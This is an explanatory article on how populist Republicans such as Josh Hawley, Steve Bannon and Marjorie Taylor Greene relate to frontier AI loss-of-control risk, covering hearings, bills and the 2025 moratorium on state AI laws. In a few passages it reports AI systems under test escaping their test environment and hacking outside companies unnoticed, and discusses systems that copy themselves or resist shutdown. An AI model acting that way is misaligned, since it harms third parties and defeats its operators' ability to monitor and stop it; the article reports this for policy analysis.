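# Populist Republicans and frontier AI risk

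## The people, the terms and the question

Since 2025 some of the strongest Republican opposition to the American AI industry has come from the party's populists, above all Senator Josh Hawley, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who sat in the House of Representatives until January 2026. All three fought a federal plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1 in July 2025. Hawley also co-wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would have the government test advanced AI for risks that include people losing control of it. These positions made the populists unexpected partners for AI safety groups, the organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They also raised the question of whether these politicians feared the technology, opposed the companies that build it, or both.

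### Hawley, Bannon and Greene

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, is the only one of the three who can introduce or vote on bills. He chairs a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee, which held a hearing on September 30, 2026 on AI systems that had hacked outside companies. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that his call there for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Most of the other Republicans on the panel stayed closer to President Trump's position that the United States has to keep ahead of China.

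Bannon was Trump's chief strategist in the White House in 2017 and holds no office now. His platform is "War Room", a political talk show on the network Real America's Voice. For *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, Inskeep (2025) visited his home studio three days before Trump's second inauguration. Bannon was already setting his movement against the billionaires gathering around Trump. By June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the show was running episode after episode against AI companies, over issues including copyright and lost jobs.

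"Populist Republican" fits Greene's years in the House better than it fits her today. She entered Congress after the 2020 election as one of Trump's loudest defenders, but had become a critic of his by the time she left. She resigned effective January 5, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026, *Resignation from the House of Representatives*). In June she said that she no longer supported the Republican Party (Lupiani, 2026, *Georgia's Marjorie Taylor Greene says she's done with Republican Party*). In September she called herself "politically homeless", though she said she still believed in "America First" (Birenbaum, 2026, *Marjorie Taylor Greene says “MAGA is dead,” calls it a cult*). She has no regular platform comparable to Bannon's. She announced a series called "Life with MTG" in June, and in August she began selling personal video messages for $150 each (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Marjorie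 Taylor Greene joins Cameo*).

### What "loss of control" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies make. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

Something close to it happened in 2026. *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes how AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into another company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not notice until the victim, the AI software platform Hugging Face, disclosed the attack, so they were in no position to stop it before then.

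A case at Meta looks similar but is arguably different. Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company in a test. A contractor had wrongly left the model with internet access, and it broke into a real company whose website used the same name. The model was trying to do roughly what its operators had asked, and the people who set up the test had made the mistake.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of loss of control from research papers, laws and international statements and found no common one. Some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence, or at least to machines more intelligent than people. Others, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, require only a "sufficiently capable machine". Several definitions require that humans have no clear path back to control, while the one in the European Union's code of practice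 for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent.

Hawley's bill has one of the broadest definitions of "loss of control". It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. A system meets the definition if it subverts its own shutdown, but also if it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that wording covers a chatbot that swears when its developer has told it not to. A politician can therefore support a bill about "loss of control" without believing that superintelligence is coming, or that anything worse than a badly behaved product is at stake.

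Stix and colleagues suggest sorting cases of loss of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). "Deviations", the least serious, do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation. Many people in AI safety groups worry most about the strict kind, and it matters which end of the scale a senator or a broadcaster has in mind.

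### Other things people fear from AI

Much of the public argument about AI concerns harms other than loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, classifies loss of control as a malfunction. It covers malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, separately, along with "systemic" risks, such as effects on the labour market. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, loss of control may arise if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

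In misuse, the system works as instructed, and the person instructing it is the source of the harm. Harm to children can occur without a hostile user or a very capable system. Matthew Raine told senators in September 2025 that a chatbot had encouraged his 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life, and the family is suing OpenAI. A product can cause this kind of harm even when its makers can still switch it off.

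Job loss and concentrated corporate power are even more distinct from loss of control, because both get worse when the technology works as its owners intend. If a company built a superintelligence that did exactly what the company told it, the fear of losing control would be gone, but there would be more reason to fear that a handful of firms could replace most workers and answer to nobody. Someone who worries only about corporate power has no particular reason to want AI that is easier for corporations to control, whereas AI safety groups want that very badly and usually want rules on the corporations as well.

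Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours a cautious approach to the technology, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the concerns of AI's critics fall into "two big buckets": acute harms and long-term or existential threats. Speeches on the populist right commonly move straight from one to the other, which makes it hard to identify the speaker's main concern.

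### The populist right and the tech right

The populist right consists of Republicans who put workers, national identity and distrust of large companies and elites ahead of free markets. The tech right consists of investors, executives and officials allied with Trump who want fast AI development with few rules. Woolf places Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel on the tech side, with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as an ally in Congress, and places Bannon, Greene and the commentator Tucker Carlson on the populist side. The two camps also disagree on immigration, because technology companies rely on visas for skilled foreign workers and much of Trump's base wants to restrict those visas.

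Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent of the conservative Daily Signal, drew a finer map on Bannon's show in January 2026. Her colleague Perrotta (2026) summarised it in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*. She counted four coalitions competing for the president's attention:

- The tech accelerationists, with Andreessen at their head, want AI development to speed up.
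- The populists want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing, and they worry that AI will replace workers.
- The national security coalition worries about Chinese influence in AI.
- The pro-family coalition worries about suicides, chatbots that manipulate children and deepfake pornography.

Mitchell described the last three as united against the accelerationists, but on her account none of them had formed around loss of control. The populists' issue was work, and anyone in the White House who feared that AI might escape its makers would have had to join a coalition formed over another issue. Her grouping is one reporter's rough account, and individuals do not always fit their coalition. People also draw different conclusions from worry about China. At Hawley's hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst cited competition with China as a reason to keep developing AI.

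Bannon fits the populist label, but his complaints go beyond populism. He objected to who holds power when he told The New York Times that the tech right were "oligarchs" who believed in "technofeudalism", in remarks that Raw Story excerpted in *'Disgusting and revolting'*. He has also called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" on his podcast, which, taken literally, is a complaint about the technology itself. AlterNet took that remark from ABC News in *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*.

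### Preemption

Much of the fighting between the two camps has been over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules in fields where it has the power to legislate. It can replace them with a national standard or with little or nothing. AI companies that sell one product in fifty states have an interest in a single set of rules, or in none. Opponents of preemption have more varied interests. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the 2025 proposal would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing powers to protect their citizens. Greene called the proposal a violation of states' rights. A Republican could hold any of these views without thinking about loss of control, so a vote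 against preemption is, by itself, weak evidence that a politician fears AI.

### Why the messenger mattered

AI safety groups had a problem with Republicans that had little to do with their arguments. Much of the early money for work on AI risk came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that many Republicans distrust. Opponents used this connection. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs (campaign groups that may spend without limit) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump called the safety community "doomers". The super PACs accused it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, an AI company whose early investors included two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex"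 for the public's poor opinion of AI.

The charge amounts to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic answers that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The charge is a weak argument about AI, because who funded a warning is a reason to check it but not evidence about whether an AI system can evade its operators. It may still work rather well politically, because most legislators cannot check the warning and have to judge the person who brings it. Joe Allen, who covers AI on "War Room", told Woolf that people look to politicians for "social proof" of how they should think. Trump signals that the technology executives are on the right side, and Allen thought that Greene and others were sending the opposite signal.

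A warning from Hawley, Bannon or Greene was harder to dismiss in this way. None of them came out of effective altruism, and nobody could plausibly accuse Bannon of trying to help a company in San Francisco. They also reached conservative audiences that the safety groups had struggled to address. But The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that these new allies did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Allies who joined because of job losses might leave once Congress had acted on that issue.

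### Three tests

Three tests help to tell fear of AI from hostility to the companies:

1. What reasons did the politician give?
2. What would the proposed remedy actually do?
3. How did the politician act when fear of AI and distrust of AI companies pointed different ways?

Stated reasons are the weakest evidence because politicians fit their words to the audience. Bannon's remarks about oligarchs and about dangerous technology show that he can give either reason when it suits his audience.

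Remedies are harder to fake, since a bill's sponsors have to name a danger and do something about it. One useful check is whether a measure would still matter if the company were careful and well-meaning. Government tests for loss of control would, because even careful engineers might build something they cannot manage. Copyright rules would do nothing about loss of control, however badly the company behaved. Many proposals fall in between. In September 2026 Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would punish the companies he distrusts and also give them a reason to keep their systems under control. The Risk Evaluation Act is mixed too. According to Roll Call, it would have the Department of Energy evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which could include loss of control, the weaponisation of a system by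 foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets.

Conduct is the best evidence of whether a politician mainly fears AI or mainly distrusts the companies building it, but few events separate the two motives. One came in September 2026, when leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development, as NPR (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. Politicians who mainly feared AI had reason to welcome the call, while those who mainly distrusted the companies had reason to suspect a scheme to shut out competitors. A government project to build superintelligence would divide people in a similar way, because it would develop the technology without the companies.

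All of this assumes that distrust of AI companies and fear of losing control of AI are separate motives, but they may be one. A person can fear loss of control because they distrust the companies in charge. If safety depends on slow and expensive care, and the firms are in a hurry and answer to investors, then a low opinion of the firms is a good reason to expect an accident. Hawley's language at his hearing fits this reading. He called AI agents "a product" and said that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." On that view, the danger is real but comes from recklessness, so a more careful maker would reduce it. Allen objects to the attempt itself. He told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could embark on, and a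 more careful company would still be making that attempt.

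## From distrust of Big Tech to alarm about AI, 2019 to spring 2025

### Hawley's complaints about the platforms

Hawley was fighting technology companies well before he took an interest in AI. As Missouri's attorney general, he opened an investigation of Google in 2017. After entering the Senate in January 2019, he complained that the big platforms censored conservatives, exploited children and bought up their competitors. Three of his bills addressed these complaints, but Congress passed none of them. The Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act (2019) would have stripped the largest platforms of their legal immunity for users' posts unless they could convince the Federal Trade Commission that they moderated without political bias. The Protecting Children from Abusive Games Act (2019), which the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal co-sponsored, would have banned the sale of randomised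 prizes, known as "loot boxes", in children's games. The Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act (2021) would have stopped companies worth more than $100 billion from buying others.

Hawley objected to things the companies did on purpose, and he brought the same complaints to AI. In July 2023 he said at a hearing that the people in AI were "all the same people" as in social media, and named Google, Microsoft and Meta.

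### The hearing with Sam Altman

By then Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

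Hawley opened by asking whether generative AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb. The bomb comparison seems to reflect worry about who controls AI more than fear of the technology itself, since a bomb is under its owner's control and Hawley went on to say that AI should serve the liberty of Americans rather than "the power of the few".

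He first asked about manipulation. He had read a paper by researchers at MIT and Google, who found that a language model trained on a group's "media diet" could predict the group's survey answers. He asked what companies, campaigns or foreign governments might do to voters with such a tool. Then he asked about a model trained on the personal data that platforms collect, which might learn exactly what holds each person's attention. Altman shared the worry about elections. On attention, he said that OpenAI did not sell advertising and did not want to keep people on its product for longer.

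Loss of control also came up that day, though mostly others raised it. Altman told Senator John Kennedy that a model should have to pass tests before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Marcus told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what his worst fear was.

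Near the end of the hearing, Hawley listed AI's dangers as he saw them: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinions, and damage to free elections. "Did I miss anything?" he asked. He then raised an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, had published that March. Its signatories wanted a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and had also warned of the risk of losing control of civilisation. Hawley did not mention that risk, but he pressed all three witnesses on whether they would pause. When Montgomery said she would rather put the time into ethics and responsible technology, he asked whether a pause would not help people develop safety standards. This was the closest he came that day to the safety groups' position, but it is weak evidence that he shared it, because a senator can ask about a pause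 to put a chief executive on the spot.

Hawley sounded more committed on lawsuits. Altman had proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. Hawley replied that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted a federal right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI take its maker to court. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and argued that the mere threat of a lawsuit is powerful.

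Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) gave election integrity and company liability top billing in its account of the day.

### The bill on Section 230

Four weeks later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their first AI bill. It concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. A separate clause protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable.

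Axios' *First look* (2023) explained that it was unclear whether the immunity covered AI companies. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its maker is arguably providing the information itself. But a company could reply that its model, at a user's request, only rearranges what other people wrote.

Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), in *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, proposed two short amendments to settle the matter. A service would lose its immunity in any civil or criminal case over conduct that "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". The bill defined generative AI as any system that can produce novel text, images, audio or other media from prompts or other data. Because "involves" is a loose word, a social network that used a language model to tidy up its users' posts might have lost its protection against lawsuits over them.

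The bill was also narrower than what Hawley had proposed in May. It would have removed a defence without creating a new right to sue, so an injured person would still have needed a claim under another law. Proskauer's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023) described the bill as removing most of the immunity. The protection for good-faith removal of content would have stayed.

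Hawley said that Congress should not repeat with AI the mistake it had made with Big Tech. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) used deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as its example. The bill might have helped someone whose face appeared in a deepfake, but it would have done very little about loss of control. If an AI system broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would sue over the break-in, not over published words, so Section 230 would probably not have protected the company even without the bill.

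In *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, Bailey (2023) accused the two senators of trying to strangle an infant industry in its crib. In December a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the industry group Chamber of Progress warned Senate leaders that the bill threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The worry about expression is reasonable, since a company that can be sued over any answer has a motive to make its chatbot refuse many questions.

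On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it. Hawley repeated his 2019 complaint in the speech, which his office excerpted in *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). He said the companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like" and the government protects them. This was a slightly odd argument, because the bill left the protection for good-faith removals alone. He also wanted parents to be able to take AI companies to court on the same terms as any other company. In another speech, published in his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*, he asked why the companies should escape accountability when their technology was encouraging people to leave their marriages or kill themselves.

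### The hearing on loss of control

The subcommittee's hearing of July 25, 2023 is a better test of Hawley's interests, because the witnesses raised loss of control with him directly. They were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio listed losing control of superhuman AI among the coming risks and guessed that good regulation could make a "rogue AI" perhaps 100 times less likely. Russell had spent much of the previous decade studying how people could keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. He proposed a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Amodei expected the threat from truly autonomous models to come later and focused on biological weapons, which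 he thought AI might help many more people build within two or three years.

Blumenthal took up the theme. He spoke of a machine that resists "any turning off" and asked whether the law should require "safety brakes".

Hawley, in his opening statement, described a different danger. He imagined a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and act as governments unto themselves, and he called that "the true nightmare". His priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. He then had three turns at questioning:

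- In the first he asked who owned the AI companies. He got Amodei to agree that press reports of Google's stake in Anthropic, $300 million for at least 10 per cent, were broadly correct, noted that Microsoft reportedly held close to 49 per cent of OpenAI, and asked whether Google would build Anthropic's model into its search engine.
- In the second he asked where the chips for AI came from and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply. He also raised a Wall Street Journal report from the day before about Kenyan contractors who earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT.
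- In the third he asked each witness what Congress should do right away, and then whether Americans should own their personal data and receive payment when AI companies use it.

None of these questions was about loss of control, but Russell, Bengio and Amodei addressed it when they answered the open-ended one. Russell called for an agency and for taking systems that behave unacceptably off the market. Bengio wanted spending on safety to match spending on capability, and Amodei wanted tests for dangers up to and including models that replicate on their own. Hawley thanked them and moved on to data rights.

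One exchange between Hawley and Amodei shows how their worries differed. Amodei explained that Anthropic trains its model to follow a written set of principles, which he called a constitution and admitted was imperfect. Hawley asked whether the company also told the model not to help massive companies make a profit. He argued that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology, and that Google would think it perfectly ethical to hold people's attention by any means possible. Amodei was describing a way to make a model do what its makers want, and Hawley was worried about the wrong people succeeding at that.

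Hawley may have said nothing about loss of control because Blumenthal had already covered it, and senators who run a hearing together may divide up the topics. His silence therefore does not prove that he dismissed the risk, but he had plenty of time and used it on other subjects. His office's summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), stressed Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs.

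People who feared loss of control were nonetheless pleased. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, described a surprising amount of attention to existential risk. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, commended the witnesses and committee members for discussing it substantively. Blumenthal and the witnesses deserved the praise. Hawley had helped give them the platform, which was of some use to the safety groups whatever he believed.

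### The licensing framework

In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published an outline for a comprehensive AI law that was closer to what the witnesses had asked for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed the outline's five parts: licensing under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

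The framework would have required companies that developed sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with the oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Its national security provisions included export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from adversaries. According to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*, it would also have let the body audit companies seeking licences, and let people sue over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms.

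Hawley's licensing proposal was more relevant to loss of control than anything else he proposed before 2025. An inspector could have refused a licence to a system that copied itself or resisted shutdown, even if the company had acted carefully and in good faith. That would have depended on what the licensing body chose to test for, which the outline mostly left open.

Hawley's support for licensing was also surprising. In May he had said that agencies get captured, and the first person to propose a licensing agency to him had been Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had warned senators that such rules could burden small firms more than large ones, and Marcus had warned of regulatory capture. A senator motivated only by distrust of the companies had good reason to refuse. Perhaps the right to sue reassured Hawley, since Blumenthal had argued in July that private lawsuits are a good check on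 a captured agency. Or Hawley may have accepted the oversight body in exchange for Blumenthal's support for the liability rules. Of the two, only Blumenthal had spoken up for licensing at the hearings, and their joint document doesn't show which parts each senator cared about.

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of that year. Congress passed no such law, and the two senators returned to the subject with separate bills beginning in July 2025.

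### Bannon, Joe Allen and transhumanism

Bannon's case against the AI companies began with the 2008 financial crisis. In an interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, that appeared by mid-May 2025, he said the crisis had convinced him a populist revolt was coming. His father had sold AT&T shares he had owned for decades, after a television commentator told viewers who would soon need cash to get out of the market, while the government rescued the banks. Bannon thought the AI companies were about to take public money too, and said they wanted at least $500 billion. OpenAI and its partners had announced the same amount in January 2025 for Stargate, a data-centre venture, but as private investment.

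Bannon was just as scornful of the argument from competition with China. In his telling, the "oligarchs" of Silicon Valley warned that the Chinese Communist Party was ahead in AI so that Washington would pay them and not break them up. The argument might have been expected to appeal to him, since he is fiercely hostile to the Chinese government.

This part of Bannon's thinking did not depend on AI. When Inskeep interviewed him in January 2025, he divided the oligarchs into Wall Street's "lords of easy money" and the technology magnates, who he said did not believe in self-government. His quarrel with Elon Musk at the time was about visas for skilled foreign workers. AI does not come up in the published interview.

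A second part of Bannon's thinking was about technology from the beginning. Transhumanism is the wish to surpass human limits through technology, such as brain implants, gene editing or a merger with machines. Joe Allen covered it for "War Room", and Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, which warned about this kind of technology some two years before Congress considered the moratorium on state AI laws.

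The religious objection begins with the belief that God made humans in his image and gave them a special place. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the central issue for many on the right is "man's place in the cosmos", which nothing else should take. Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian, said AI developers are trying to build "a de facto God", and that even a committed atheist should find this disturbing.

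Allen's argument overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI but does not depend on it. In his view, a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction would still be an idol, so better testing would not answer his objection. In this respect he is more opposed to the technology than most AI safety groups, many of which would welcome superintelligence if somebody could make it safe. His objection also covers brain implants and designer babies, which need not involve a machine escaping human control.

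Other believers drew milder conclusions. In a May 2025 letter to the White House, a group of Christian ministers asked for the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and said they did not want it to slow down. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed the letter, told Woolf that he lets his students use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it.

### What Bannon said about AI by June 2025

In the Salient interview Bannon described several technologies "converging" on a singularity: artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board), robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and advanced chips. The word usually refers to the point at which AI can improve itself and progress escapes human control, but Bannon used it for a point at which there would be "enhanced" humans and parents would have to decide whether to enhance their children. He guessed that at least a third of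 the population would say yes, and that the children of families who refused on religious grounds would fall behind. He also expected AI to wipe out entry-level administrative and technology jobs before blue-collar ones, and he thought the country would need "some regulatory apparatus", but he did not mention an AI system that its makers could not stop.

Bannon sounded more alarmed by June, when Salon quoted a recent episode of "War Room". He named three men, Amodei, Musk and Altman, as the "four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said that AI would bring the most radical transformation in human history and that "the most irresponsible people" were in charge of it, people who wanted eternal life, money and power. "It must be stopped," he said. Allen told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally. But he thought Bannon was serious in calling transhumanism a blasphemy against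 the Holy Spirit, and meant it more literally than Allen himself would.

By then the House had already passed the moratorium and the Senate was rewriting it, so these remarks are not evidence that Bannon wanted AI stopped before he had a bill to defeat. He was also feuding with Musk and had called on Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. But Bannon's concern about machines remaking humanity goes back at least to *Dark Aeon*, so he probably did not invent his alarm for these fights. There is less evidence that he feared humans would lose control of AI. He said that irresponsible people were setting off the greatest change in history, and he may well have expected them to lose control of it, but in these remarks he attacked their motives and lack of faith and did not say whether they could control what they were building.

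## The ban on state AI laws and the 99 to 1 vote, May to July 2025

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium, which would stop states from enforcing AI laws, in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea. House Republicans then put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried most of President Trump's agenda for 2025. The bill was mainly about taxes, health care and the border, and opposition to the moratorium gained strength only after the House passed the bill.

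### The House text

For ten years after becoming law, the bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, listed the narrow exceptions, including measures that promote innovation and laws that apply generally, not just to AI.

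The ban was on enforcement, so it would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 existing state AI laws and nearly 1,000 more pending. The ban would also have covered much more than chatbots. A later Senate version defined an automated decision system as, roughly, any software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. This definition would include a program that ranks job applicants.

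The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called preemption without a replacement unprecedented. Under the bill, states could not have enforced a requirement that companies test frontier models for loss of control, or rules on hiring software and deepfakes, until 2035.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The same day, Sullivan (2025) pointed out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the moratorium was in a section about modernising the federal government's own information technology.

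### The Senate version and the broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes other bills usually need. The Byrd rule keeps policy changes unrelated to the budget out of such bills, and a flat ban on state AI laws looked a lot like one of those changes. Even Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who liked the idea, told Fortune (2025) in May that he was unsure it could get through the Senate's procedures.

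Cruz responded by making the ban a condition of federal money, in a version his committee released on June 5. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose broadband subsidies. On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that this version complied with the Byrd rule, according to CFO Dive. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that by June 25 Cruz was calling the measure voluntary and a "temporary pause".

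How voluntary the ban was depended on how much money a state would lose by refusing it. Cruz said that only a new fund of $500 million was at stake. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, said that a state could lose its share of the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme. They were still arguing about this on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Spread evenly over fifty states, Cruz's figure comes to about $10 million each, which most states could turn down fairly easily. Cantwell's comes to about $850 million each, which hardly any state could turn down.

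The final Senate version, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), gives Cantwell's reading some support. It would have let the official in charge take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that had accepted any of the new money and then broken the condition, and that phrase was not limited to the new money. A state that accepted nothing from the new fund would apparently not have been at risk of losing grants this way.

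If Cruz was right about the money, the Senate version was far weaker than the House's, particularly for frontier AI. Several of the leading AI companies are based in California, which could have given up about $10 million and regulated them anyway.

### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the ban wanted a single set of national rules. Without one, the strictest large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country, because building separate products for separate states is expensive. Moreno told Fortune that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution makes interstate commerce a federal matter. Supporters said a pause would give Congress time to write national rules, and companies would not have to comply with fifty sets of state rules in the meantime.

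This is a better argument for a national standard than for a moratorium, since the bill did not require Congress to write a standard. Supporters could answer that the pause has to come first because states defend their rules once they have them. But a company that has already escaped state regulation has much less reason to want a federal law, and the pause could easily have become permanent. In the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, made the simpler objection that plenty of other industries already cope with different rules in different places.

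The other main argument was competition with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the moratorium would let American companies build technology for the military and critical industries "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also backed it publicly. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and an executive at an AI startup, said it would stop California and New York from handing the future to Communist China.

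Conservative opponents of the moratorium mostly shared the goal of beating China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told the Associated Press that everyone in the conservative movement wanted this but that they had "different prescriptions" for doing it. The China argument also fits some state laws much better than others. A rule against sexual deepfakes does little to slow the training of a better model, while a rule that companies must test frontier models before releasing them might slow development somewhat. The argument was therefore strongest against the kind of state law that AI safety groups most wanted, and the populists who opposed the moratorium were mostly defending other kinds.

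### Greene's reversal

Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill on May 22. On June 3 she wrote on X that she had not known the moratorium was in it, that she was "adamantly OPPOSED", and that she would have voted no if she had known. She said she would vote against the bill if the moratorium was still there when it returned to the House for a vote on the Senate's changes.

Admitting that she had not read what she voted for was embarrassing, but it drew attention to how much her vote mattered. If she had voted no in May and nobody else had changed sides, the bill would have failed 214 to 215. The leadership might have found another vote, but its margin was very small.

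She gave two reasons. The first was that the moratorium violated states' rights, an objection that would apply equally to a federal ban on state milk regulations and doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. The second was about AI itself. According to the Associated Press, she wrote that "we have no idea" what it will be able to do over the coming decade, and she called it potentially dangerous to leave AI unchecked while the states could not act.

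A strict federal law that required testing of frontier models and displaced state rules would separate the two concerns. Someone who cared only about states' rights would oppose it, while someone who worried only about unknown capabilities might welcome it. Ten years is also a long time to promise not to regulate something nobody can predict. A two-year ban would ease the worry about capabilities considerably, but it would still take power away from the states.

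Her second reason is the closest any prominent Republican opponent came to expressing fear of the technology itself, but it was not quite a warning about loss of control. Unknown capabilities could include escaping human control, doing most office jobs or producing perfect forgeries, and her post did not single out any of these. Her argument does not depend on a particular disaster, which may be why it was easy to make.

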